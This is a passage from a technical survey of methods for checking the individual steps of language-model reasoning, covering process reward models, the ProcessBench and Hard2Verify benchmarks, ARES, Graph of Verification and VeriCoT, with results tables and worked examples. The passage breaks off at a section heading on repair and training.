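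These averages come from different base models and training sets, so small differences between papers mean little. But labels on individual steps still seem to help a PRM locate errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) compared several PRMs on ProcessBench, and the one trained on automatically guessed labels had a very low F1. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on a large number of additional step labels, had the best overall result, although the paper's own PRM did better on the MATH part.

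### Labels from programs

A program can calculate exact labels if the problem is formal enough. In April 2026, Pisano and Navigli generated about a million labelled steps from planning puzzles such as stacking blocks and the Tower of Hanoi. For each move, a planner works out what can still happen and assigns one of five rewards:

| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Legal, but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
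| Requires going back to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest solution | 1 |

This scale reflects both whether a move is valid and whether a solution can still be reached. A move like 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24 would get 0.25, because it is legal but leaves no solution. Adding the puzzle data to existing training sets improved PRMs in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

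Most written mathematics has no such planner. *LeanPRM* (October 2026) translates each step into Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and labels the step by whether the check succeeds. Its appendix includes a correct step that gets a negative label because of an error in the translation. The step uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean version names the corresponding library result in a form that the library doesn't accept, so the check fails.

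### Hard2Verify

Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, and models from 2024 or earlier wrote the solutions. By 2025, language models could write proofs for olympiad problems. A proof has no short answer to compare, so a checker has to read the argument. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test for this situation.

Hard2Verify uses 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and 200 were left after badly formatted ones were removed, with 1,860 steps in total. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking every step, and their marks went through three rounds of review. They marked 780 steps as wrong. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong steps.

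The annotators counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake, or used a result without stating and justifying it properly. Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 verifiers, of which 6 were PRMs and the rest were general language models prompted to check solutions. The table gives F1 scores, calculated with the same formula as in ProcessBench, for three tasks: judging each step, judging whether the whole solution is correct, and finding the first error.

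| Verifier (October 2025) | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.7 | 81.9 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

At finding the first wrong step, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. These verifiers' ability to find errors in one kind of solution largely failed to carry over to another.

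But the two tests also differ in what they count as an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity, whereas Hard2Verify requires every step to justify the results it uses. A PRM that learned the looser standard will pass unjustified steps that the Hard2Verify annotators marked as wrong. *LeanPRM* reports the opposite mismatch. Its labels mark the first unjustified step, and the number of ProcessBench solutions in which the model reported an error too early rose during training from 158 to 236 and then 379. The paper says this difference probably explains most of the model's shortfall on ProcessBench, but it doesn't test the explanation. It is also unknown how much of the fall to 37.3 comes from the stricter standard and how much from harder mathematics.

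An F1 of 37.3 is poor for finding the first wrong step, but far better than chance. The average solution has 9.3 steps, so a guesser that reports no error half the time and otherwise picks a step at random would be right on 50 percent of the correct solutions and about 5 percent of the faulty ones, for an F1 of about 10. Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs' results as well below random guessing because they set chance at an F1 of 50, which is the right baseline for a yes-or-no judgement but too high for naming a step.

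### The errors that verifiers missed

Weaker general models accept more of the wrong steps, and the weakest accept almost every step. GPT-4.1's published scores for single steps, an F1 of 24.7 and a plain average accuracy of 56.2 percent, imply that it accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps and caught only about 14 percent of the wrong ones. About 39 percent of the steps it accepted would therefore be wrong, compared with 42 percent of all steps.

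Pandit and colleagues examined what kinds of errors Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, missed when checking solutions to several IMO-level problems. It repeatedly accepted claims with incomplete support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that an equation held in general but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps, while the human annotators rejected them. Neither step contains an obvious miscalculation, so the verifier has to notice that something is missing.

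Scores also depend on whether the verifier is asked to name the first error directly or to judge every step. In the second case, the first step it rejects is its answer. Judging every step raised GPT-5 from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8, but it lowered Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the longer task makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps well. So part of Gemini's low score in the table comes from the prompt.

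### More computation and self-checking

Verifiers scored higher when they reasoned for longer before answering. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, step F1 rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 improved by a relative 12.3 percent, which implies a rise from about 76 to 86.

Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over 4 to 16 short judgements from gpt-oss-20B, and it did about as well as a single judgement. They suggest that checking a solution is a sequential task, so spending more time on each step helps more than making several quick judgements. Voting removes errors that vary from one run to the next, but if a verifier fails to detect the same missing case every time, all of its votes will be wrong.

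The same models wrote the solutions and served as verifiers, so Pandit and colleagues could also test self-checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9 percent of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1 percent of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models'. Gemini may be biased toward its own work, or its mistakes may be harder to see, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's solutions. GPT-5's results varied less across the three models' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct, whichever model wrote it. All three verifiers found errors most easily in Claude's solutions, which were the weakest.

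Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking is easier than solving, because on most problems a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a model can match its solving score without detecting a single error. If 60 percent of its steps are correct and it accepts all of them, it judges 60 percent correctly. The comparison therefore shows that the models do better than blind acceptance, but it doesn't show that a weak model can check a strong one.

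### Judging a whole proof

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues studied a simpler task, in which the verifier reads a complete proof and decides whether it is correct. They used three sets of olympiad-level proofs that language models had written and people had graded. In the two sets with grades from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct.

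They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models. Accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed proofs, ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were up to about 10 percent less accurate and up to about 25 percent less consistent, where consistency is the share of proofs that get the same verdict in three separate runs.

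Most of the difference in accuracy between the smaller models and the frontier models came from false acceptance. On average, the smaller models passed flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, while false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues found two common patterns. In one, the verifier repeats the flawed argument and approves it. In the other, it works out a missing justification itself, then credits the proof with it. The second pattern is hard to avoid for a model that can solve the problem, because it knows how to fill the gap.

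The prompt had a large effect even on frontier models. A prompt demanding strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 percent, because the model rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a verifier focused on single steps misses how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

To find better prompts, the researchers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, repeatedly revise a set of prompts and test them on 140 flawed proofs. With the best single prompt, gpt-oss-120B found the right error in 108 proofs, while a set of twelve prompts missed only 3 of the 140 errors. One of the twelve makes use of the second failure pattern by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial. These counts are less certain than they would be with human marking, because GPT-5 Mini identified the errors in advance and people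 checked only 15 of its descriptions.

A system that rejected a proof after any negative verdict from these prompts would also reject many correct proofs. The final version therefore runs a general prompt five times and seven specialized prompts once each, and accepts the proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are positive. If the runs were independent and each accepted 80 percent of correct proofs and 40 percent of flawed ones, this rule would accept about 93 percent of correct proofs and 6 percent of flawed ones.

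Real runs are far from independent, but the vote still helped. On one of the three sets, Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy rose from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, about the level of the frontier models, and its consistency rose from 76.8 to 92.0 percent. (The paper's abstract puts the largest gain in accuracy at 9.1 percent, slightly below the 9.7 points these figures imply.) The smaller model needs twelve runs per proof to reach that accuracy, so it isn't necessarily cheaper to use.

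The original figures also suggest why the prompts have to differ. If a model were right 75.5 percent of the time, with errors independent between runs, three runs would agree only about 45 percent of the time. Qwen3.5-35B's three runs agreed 76.8 percent of the time, so it must have repeated many of its mistakes. Running the same prompt again can't correct those mistakes, which fits the failure of voting on Hard2Verify. A different prompt can direct the model to something it overlooked.

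Grading a whole proof is easier than locating an error because a verifier can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason and still give the correct verdict. On the same Hard2Verify solutions, GPT-5 scored 89.5 for grading whole proofs and 69.7 for locating the first error, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 and 52.5. A verdict is enough to choose among finished proofs, but keeping the sound part of a failed proof during a search requires locating the first error.

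## ARES: judging a step when earlier steps may be wrong

ProcessBench doesn't cover steps after the first wrong one. But some later steps build on the mistake and others don't, and a search program that reuses parts of a failed solution has to tell them apart. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes ARES, a method that scores every step, including those after a mistake.

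### Valid steps from wrong results

Their opening example asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. A faulty solution has five steps:

1. Let the numerator be x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. We know that x/(3x − 7) = 3/5.
4. Therefore, 5x = 9x − 20.
5. Finally, we get x = 5.

Step 3 miscopies 2/5 as 3/5. Step 4 is invalid, because multiplying out step 3 gives 9x − 21. Step 5 solves the equation in step 4 correctly, but the right answer to the original problem is 14. A judge that receives the whole chain may well pass step 5, since its input includes step 4 and step 5 follows from step 4.

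A step is locally valid if it follows from whatever it uses. It is supported by the facts only if it is locally valid and every earlier step it uses is also supported. Step 5 is locally valid but unsupported, which You and colleagues call a propagated error. Support doesn't determine whether a conclusion is true, since two mistakes may cancel out and the given facts may be false. ARES takes those facts as true. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) points out that local checks can't establish whether a solution starts from valid premises.

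Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, measured how well judges recognize propagated errors in grade-school math solutions that reached a wrong answer. With the question and all earlier steps in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 12 percent of the propagated errors correctly and GPT-4o 13.2 percent. These figures slightly understate the judges' ability, because a judge got no credit for calling such a step an ordinary error.

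Their own method, PARC, first has a model list the earlier steps that each step uses. A judge then checks the step against those premises alone, and a program marks an otherwise correct step as a propagated error if one of its premises is wrong. This raised the two models' results to 57.5 and 44.9 percent. It also caused more false rejections. Accuracy on correct steps fell from 96.8 to 88.8 percent for Llama and from 95.8 to 94.2 percent for GPT-4o.

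### Keeping and dropping premises

ARES needs no list of premises, only a step verifier, which You and colleagues call an entailment model. In their main experiments, the verifier is GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge how likely it is that the premises support the conclusion. It picks one of seven labels, which a program converts to a number, such as 1.0 for "very likely", 0.8 for "likely" and 0.2 for "unlikely".

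ARES then runs through the solution many times:

1. Keep each given fact with a preset probability, 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. Take the next step of the solution, and record how strongly the statements kept so far entail it.
3. Keep this step with a probability equal to the recorded score. Otherwise, drop it for the rest of the run.
4. Repeat stages 2 and 3 up to the last step.
5. After N runs, average the scores recorded for each step.

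The average estimates the step's soundness score:

soundness score = sum, over all combinations of earlier statements, of (probability of keeping exactly that combination) × (entailment score of the step from that combination)

Twenty uncertain statements already have over a million combinations, so ARES samples them instead of calculating the sum.

We can work through steps 3 to 5 of the fraction problem with invented scores, assuming that ARES always keeps the facts and the first two steps. Suppose the entailment model partly misses the copying error and gives step 3 a score of 0.3. It gives step 4 a score of 0.4 when step 3 is among the premises and 0.1 when it isn't. The soundness score of step 4 is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. Step 5 has four possible sets of premises:

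| Step 3 | Step 4 | Probability | Entailment score of step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Kept | Dropped | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Dropped | Kept | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Dropped | Dropped | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.0 |

The soundness score of step 5 is 0.12 + 0.018 + 0.07 + 0 = 0.208. If the same entailment model always received all earlier steps, it would score step 5 at 1.0. With a threshold of 0.5, it would reject steps 3 and 4 but accept step 5, the answer, whereas ARES would reject all three.

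The minimum rule in NLProofS also prevents a conclusion from scoring higher than its premises, but the program has to know what the premises are. ARES gets a similar effect because its entailment model gives a lower score when a needed premise is missing. When each step depends entirely on the one before, the soundness score equals the product of the entailment scores. Scores therefore fall as the chain grows, as they do with Entailer's product, and a fixed threshold may reject sound steps late in a long solution. You et al. chose the threshold for each dataset using labelled examples.

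### What the guarantee covers

Each run records a score between 0 and 1 for every step, and the runs are independent. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an average of N such scores is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For a solution with m steps, the probability that at least one average is off by that much is at most m times as large. Setting this limit to δ and solving for N gives the number of runs:

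N ≥ ln(2m/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

ARES sets both ε and δ to 0.1, so all the averages are within 0.1 of the exact soundness scores with at least 90 percent probability. This takes 231 runs for a solution with five steps, 265 for ten and 346 for fifty. The number of runs grows slowly with the length of the solution, but halving ε quadruples it.

The theorem bounds only the sampling error, which is the difference between the average over the runs and the score that infinitely many runs would give. Both depend on the entailment model. If that model gave every step a score of 1.0, the theorem would hold with no sampling error, but ARES would pass every wrong step. More runs can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, just as repeated votes failed to help on Hard2Verify. You et al. acknowledge that a poorly calibrated model makes the scores unreliable. Their conversion of labels to numbers doesn't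 ensure calibration, since 80 percent of the steps labelled "likely" need not follow from their premises.

### Results on four benchmarks

Two of the benchmarks contain reasoning from existing datasets. PRMBench has original and altered mathematical solutions, and DeltaBench has very long chains of reasoning. You et al. built the other two to contain propagated errors. In ClaimTrees, a solution applies abstract rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG", and a program removes one of the rules it needs. CaptainCookRecipes removes an ingredient from a recipe in the same way, so every later step that depends on it lacks support.

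The ARES paper compares its method with seven others. The table includes three of these, all using GPT-4o-mini: a judge that scores the whole chain at once, a verifier that receives all earlier steps as premises, and one that receives only the given facts. The other four mostly compare a step with one statement at a time, so they miss errors that involve several premises. Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for detecting sound steps and one for unsound steps.

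| Method | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees | Recipes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 64.0 | 70.8 | 90.3 | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| Whole-chain judge | 64.3 | 38.1 | 62.8 | 53.0 | 54.6 |
| All earlier steps | 59.6 | 69.9 | 49.1 | 42.8 | 55.4 |
| Facts only | 48.4 | 59.4 | 61.9 | 58.9 | 57.2 |

You et al. report that ARES averages 72.1 percent, a lead of 8.2 points. That lead is apparently over the best competing result on each of the four datasets, and those results come from three different methods. No single competing method averages within about 15 points of ARES.

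Nearly all of ARES's lead comes from the two datasets built for this purpose. The whole-chain judge matches ARES on PRMBench, and the verifier that receives all earlier steps matches it on DeltaBench. You et al. explain that errors propagate less in natural data and that annotators don't always mark propagated errors. If the labels count a propagated error as correct, a verifier loses points for rejecting it. The natural benchmarks therefore can't establish how useful ARES is for real solutions.

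With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller entailment model, ARES loses its lead. It averages 59.4 percent, the same as the average of the best competing result on each dataset, and comes first only on ClaimTrees. You et al. found that this model often accepts whatever step comes next, so ARES drops too few premises.

The length of the chain matters most on ClaimTrees. The following Macro-F1 scores are for a version of ARES that always keeps the given facts:

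| Steps | ARES | Whole-chain judge | All earlier steps | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 67.3 | 82.4 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 75.0 | 53.8 | 61.6 |
| 20 | 97.8 | 58.6 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| 50 | 89.0 | 38.5 | 34.0 | 44.8 |

In one of these chains, step 7 derives SG from a rule that doesn't exist, and step 8 applies a real rule to SG. The verifier that receives all earlier steps rejects step 7 but gives step 8 a score of 1.00, while ARES gives step 8 a score of 0.00. Longer chains have more steps like step 8 after the missing rule. If half of all steps are sound, a verifier that accepts every step gets a Macro-F1 of 33, and at 50 steps the verifier that receives all earlier steps scores barely higher. When You and colleagues instead inserted errors that no later step used, every method in the table scored above 96 percent except the one that receives only the facts.

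A process reward model can also serve as the entailment model. On ten-step ClaimTrees chains, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 59.4 in its ordinary use and 73.3 within ARES. But the same model scored 71.5 as a verifier that receives all earlier steps, so most of this improvement doesn't come from dropping premises.

You and colleagues also had each method choose between the correct and the altered version of a PRMBench solution. Ranked by the score of the final step alone, ARES chose correctly 66 percent of the time and the next best method 31 percent. Random choice would give 50 percent, so the other methods probably often gave both versions the same score, with ties counted as failures. Ranked by the average step score, the verifier given all earlier steps chose correctly 79 percent of the time and ARES 73 percent.

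### The cost in model calls

A verifier that checks each step once needs ten calls for a ten-step solution, while ARES could need 2,650. The actual number is much lower because many runs reach the same step with the same premises, so the program can reuse a stored answer. The number You et al. measured ranged from 3 percent of the theoretical number on five-step ClaimTrees chains to 31 percent on DeltaBench, where the entailment model was less certain.

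Fewer runs also work fairly well. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the runs for a ten-step solution from 265 to 17. Macro-F1 drops from 64.0 to 59.5 on PRMBench and from 70.8 to 68.7 on DeltaBench, and changes little on the other two benchmarks. A guarantee that a score is within 0.4 of the exact value is almost useless, so the practical results don't depend much on the theorem.

On ClaimTrees, ARES may not need sampling. You et al. tested a version in which the entailment model answers only yes or no and ARES always keeps the facts. Every run is then identical, so one call per step is enough. This version scored 96.2 percent on ten-step chains and 88.6 percent on fifty-step chains, about as well as the version with graded scores. The gain on this dataset therefore comes from dropping rejected steps. You et al. suggest that sampling might matter more where the inferences are ambiguous.

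### Graph of Verification

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Verification*, use yes-or-no judgements and stop at the first rejection. Their method, GoV, represents a solution as a graph with arrows from premises to conclusions. A program orders the graph so that every premise comes before the conclusions that use it, and a language model then checks the steps in that order:

a step passes = (all its premises have passed) and (the model accepts the step, given premises that have passed)

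Up to the first rejection, this matches the yes-or-no version of ARES with all facts kept and all earlier steps as premises. ARES then drops the rejected step and continues, while GoV reports it as the first error. GoV therefore can't identify later steps that don't depend on the mistake. This doesn't matter for locating the first error, and the formal definition in *Verify to Amplify* (2026) allows a verifier to output anything after a faulty step.

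The first test of GoV used number triangles. Starting from a row of four-digit numbers, each new row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, until one number is left. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. In about half of the 500 triangles of each size, a program changed one digit of one sum. GoV checked each addition with only its two operands as premises. On the largest triangles, Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 98.1 with GoV and 49.5 when it judged the whole solution at once. (This F1 combines accuracy on correct and faulty solutions, as in ProcessBench.)

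Here the program has every premise in advance. On ProcessBench it does not, and Fang and colleagues did not try to extract a graph. Instead, GoV checked the paragraphs in order, using all earlier accepted paragraphs as premises.

| Model and problems | Whole solution | GoV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 75.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | 60.7 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, OlympiadBench | 48.9 | 62.2 |
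| Llama 3.3 70B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 54.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, OlympiadBench | 46.0 | 60.5 |

On OlympiadBench, GoV raised the share of faulty solutions in which Llama located the first error from 30.9 to 57.0 percent, but it also raised the share of correct solutions that Llama rejected from 10.0 to 35.4 percent. GoV stops at the first rejection, so a single false rejection is enough to fail a correct solution. If a model wrongly rejects 2 percent of valid steps, independently, a correct solution with 28 steps passes only 57 percent of the time. This may be why GoV did much worse when Wang, Yang and colleagues repeated the triangle test with Llama 3.3 70B in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026). Its score fell from 99.4 with two starting numbers to 46.6 with eight.

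GoV also scored higher than PARC on the MATH problems, 75.2 against 66.5 with Qwen2.5-72B. Fang and colleagues attribute this to PARC's unreliable selection of premises. The result is consistent with the finding that a shorter list of premises helps to recognize propagated errors, because GoV stops before any propagated error can occur and so has less to gain from a shorter list.

### When the dependence is misread

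PARC depends most directly on identifying each step's premises correctly. On MATH problems, GPT-4o found 89.8 percent of the reference premises, and 69.4 percent of the premises it listed were in the reference. If a needed premise is missing, a valid step can look invalid. Mukherjee and colleagues consider an extra premise harmless, and it is for checking the step itself, but if that premise is wrong, the program will mark the step as a propagated error even though the step doesn't depend on it.

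The dependence can also change as a model writes. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that reasoning models check and correct earlier steps mid-solution, with about 19 such local checks per solution. Later steps usually build on the correction. GoV would stop at the original mistake even if the model fixed it two lines later. ARES could drop the mistake and keep the correction, provided the entailment model correctly classifies the correction as following from the remaining premises.

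ARES has no explicit structure to misread, but it relies on the entailment model to give a low score when a needed premise is missing. In an omelette recipe from CaptainCookRecipes, the available ingredients don't include cilantro, so by the recipe's rules the cook can't prepare the egg mixture, and no later step that depends on it has support. ARES scores cooking the tomatoes at 0.01, so it almost never keeps that step. Scooping the cooked tomatoes out of the pan gets 0.21, though it also lacks support, probably because it is a natural next step in a recipe. The threshold still rejects it, but a model that filled in missing premises more freely would pass it.

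False rejections also affect later steps. If the entailment model gives a valid step a score of 0.1, ARES drops it in nine runs out of ten, and every step that needs it is judged without it in those runs. A single misjudged step can therefore make the rest of a sound solution look like propagated errors.

Both ARES and GoV judge a step only by what comes before it. You et al. require this so that later mistakes can't affect the judgement of an earlier step. Wang et al. consider it a weakness, because a mistake may look plausible until its consequences appear. A perfect judge of entailment wouldn't need the later steps, but a fallible one can use them as evidence. Wang et al.'s method, PRO, also checks whether each step can support the next, then rewrites suspected steps to test whether the inconsistency disappears. On medical reasoning, PRO located 27 to 42 percent of first errors, depending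 on the model, compared with 12 to 34 percent for GoV. But PRO accepted fewer correct solutions with all four models, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

The division into steps can also hide an error. ARES keeps or drops each step as a whole, so if a step contains one supported claim and one unsupported claim, later steps can use both or neither. *NCV* (2025) splits steps into single assertions before checking them. The ARES paper leaves such splitting to future work and notes that it would require even more model calls.

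## VeriCoT: translating steps into logic for a solver

ARES can only be as reliable as its entailment model, which is a language model and can misjudge a step. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) instead checks steps with a solver, a program that draws exact inferences. VeriCoT translates each step of a written solution into a logical formula, and the solver tests whether the formula follows from what is already established. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* also uses a solver, but its problems come with formulas, while VeriCoT has to write its own for texts such as tax rules and medical abstracts.

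### From a sentence to a verdict

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, splits the solution into steps and translates them into formulas in first-order logic, which has names for objects, relations between them, and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". The solver, Z3, then checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. This check shows that the established formulas contradict a step if they can't all be true together with it, and that they entail the step if they can't all be true together with its negation.

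The program handles each step as follows:

1. The language model translates the step, using the names and relations it has already defined. If these aren't enough, it defines new ones and tries again, up to three times.
2. Z3 tests whether the established formulas contradict the step. If they do, the program reports a contradiction and moves on.
3. Z3 tests whether they entail the step. If they do, the step passes and joins them.
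4. Otherwise, the language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common knowledge, and translates these as well. The program discards any that contradict the established formulas and adds the rest, and Z3 tests the step again.

A solution passes only if every step does.

In Feng and colleagues' main example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The source document says that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The solution begins by restating Charlie's birth year and household, which the language model finds in the question. The next step needs a premise that neither the question nor the document contains:

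```
Step           Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023
Formula        age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18
Established    birthYear(Charlie) = 2005
First test     no contradiction, but no entailment either
Added premise  for all people x and years y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)
Second test    entailment, because 2023 − 2005 = 18
```

The solution's next step is that a child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies. The document's limit of 21 is higher, so Z3 can derive this narrower rule from it. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies follows without any further premise.

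The verdict depends on the exact formulas. The added premise sets only an upper limit on Charlie's age, so an age of 10 satisfies both the premise and "Charlie is at most 15". Z3 therefore wouldn't find a contradiction, although Feng and colleagues write that the system would report one, as a person would expect. The step would count as unsupported unless the language model also added a lower limit.

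### Contradicted, unsupported and untranslatable steps

The paper's example of a contradiction comes from a question about whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can be used to deliver drugs. According to an early step, these pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. The language model added, as common knowledge, that large therapeutic polymers weigh more than that. According to the last step, such polymers can pass through the pores, and Z3 found that the same molecule would then have to be both within the limit and above it.

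Unsupported steps are the most common failure. In a logic puzzle about animals, one solution correctly argues that the mouse visits the rabbit, but along the way it claims that the only case of one animal eating another is the mouse eating the tiger. The puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. The program probably reported the claim as unsupported instead of contradictory because it hadn't yet translated the fact about the rabbit when it tested for contradictions.

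VeriCoT rejected a solution to a tax question because it said there "might be jurisdictional implications" to the employer being American, and VeriCoT's formulas cannot express possibility. This was a false rejection, since the remark had no bearing on the answer and the argument was otherwise acceptable.

The published algorithm still adds an unsupported step to the established formulas, but not a contradicted or untranslatable one. Later steps can therefore build on an unsupported claim and pass, which is the problem that ARES addresses. The solution as a whole still fails, but a search program couldn't rely on the later steps' individual verdicts to decide which of them to reuse.

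### Wrong translations

Z3's inferences are exact, but they apply to the formulas, and the formulas may not mean what the text means. The animal puzzle provides an example that the paper doesn't discuss. One step says that since the tiger visits the mouse, and the mouse is big if anything visits it, the mouse is big. The published formula amounts to this:

if (the tiger visits the mouse) and (the mouse is big whenever something visits it), then (the mouse is big)

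This formula is true whatever the tiger does, so Z3 passes it without using any fact from the puzzle. The original sentence includes the claim that the tiger visits the mouse, but the formula only gives what would follow if it did. The translations of the next two steps, including the final conclusion, have the same flaw. Translated this way, the step "the rabbit chases the tiger, and whatever chases the tiger is round, so the rabbit is round" would pass, even though one of the puzzle's stated facts is that the rabbit does not chase the tiger.

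The conclusion about the mouse does follow from the puzzle's facts, so the mistranslation does no harm here. In the more troubling hemichannel example, the language model responded to the contradiction by rewriting its solution around Cx43, one kind of connexin hemichannel, and the new version passed. But under its formulas, hemichannels still let through only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, macromolecules weigh more than that, and Cx43 lets macromolecules through. The last step also requires a Cx43 channel to exist, so the formulas can all be true only if there are no macromolecules. Z3 finds no contradiction because none of the formulas requires a macromolecule to exist. The original version failed because its last step did require one.

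Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the formulas follow from the added premises, and can't guarantee that the text or the premises are correct. They don't report how often the translations are wrong.

### Which solutions pass

VeriCoT was tested on three datasets. ProofWriter has 400 test questions, all artificial puzzles like those in RuleTaker. BioASQ has 340 biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has 367 questions about tax law. The table's last column is calculated from the published figures.

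| Dataset | All solutions: correct answer | Solutions that pass | Passing solutions: correct answer | Failing solutions: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues describe the verdict as a strong predictor of a correct answer. The figures support this for the puzzles, where passing solutions were right far more often than failing ones. On BioASQ and SARA, the differences are about 4 and 8 points and could be due to chance, since only 86 and 56 solutions passed.

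The ProofWriter results also give a rough minimum for the share of passing solutions that are faulty. About 11 of the 181 passing solutions, or 6 percent, had a wrong answer. Each puzzle's facts and rules determine its correct answer, so a sound argument can't lead to a wrong one. Each of the 11 must therefore involve a wrong translation, a false added premise, or a final answer that doesn't match the solution's own conclusion. The true share may be higher, since a faulty solution can also end in the right answer.

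Most solutions fail verification, including most of those with correct answers on BioASQ and SARA. On SARA, about two thirds of all solutions had the right answer but didn't pass. Some of these surely contained errors, but Feng and colleagues didn't compare the verdicts with human judgements of the steps, so the number of false rejections is unknown. A later method, *NSF-CoT*, combines a solver with a language model that judges entailment. This might reduce false rejections, but verdicts that depend on the language model lose the solver's exactness.

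### The added premises

Nearly all the solutions that pass depend on premises that the language model supplied. When Feng and colleagues stopped the model from supplying them, only 3.3 percent of solutions passed on ProofWriter, 2.9 percent on BioASQ and 0.6 percent on SARA. People and language models leave obvious premises unstated, so a solver that cannot add any will reject almost every ordinary argument. But if a program can add premises freely, it can make almost any argument valid, a weakness that Entailer shares.

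As a safeguard, a language model checks the premises. If a premise is attributed to the question or a document, the model judges whether that source supports it. If a premise is common knowledge, the model judges whether it is acceptable in context and whether the step needs it.

| Premises | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the source: supported by it | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
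| Common knowledge: acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| Common knowledge: needed for the step | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

Feng and colleagues take these figures as evidence of high quality, but one bad premise can make a solution fail. If a SARA solution relied on three common-knowledge premises, each with an independent 83.9 percent chance of being acceptable, all three would be acceptable only 59 percent of the time. The figures also depend on the judgements of a language model, which may make the same mistakes that produced the bad premises.

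The tax question shows how much a conclusion can depend on a premise the language model supplies. The source says only that Section 3306(c)(1) applies to agricultural labor. The language model added that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labor, and labelled this as common knowledge. From that premise, it follows that the section covers Bob, a farm worker. But whether a tax provision covers everyone who does a certain kind of work is a legal question, and such provisions often have exceptions. The language model had defined a relation for whether a section has exceptions, but none of the published formulas use it.

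### Repair and training

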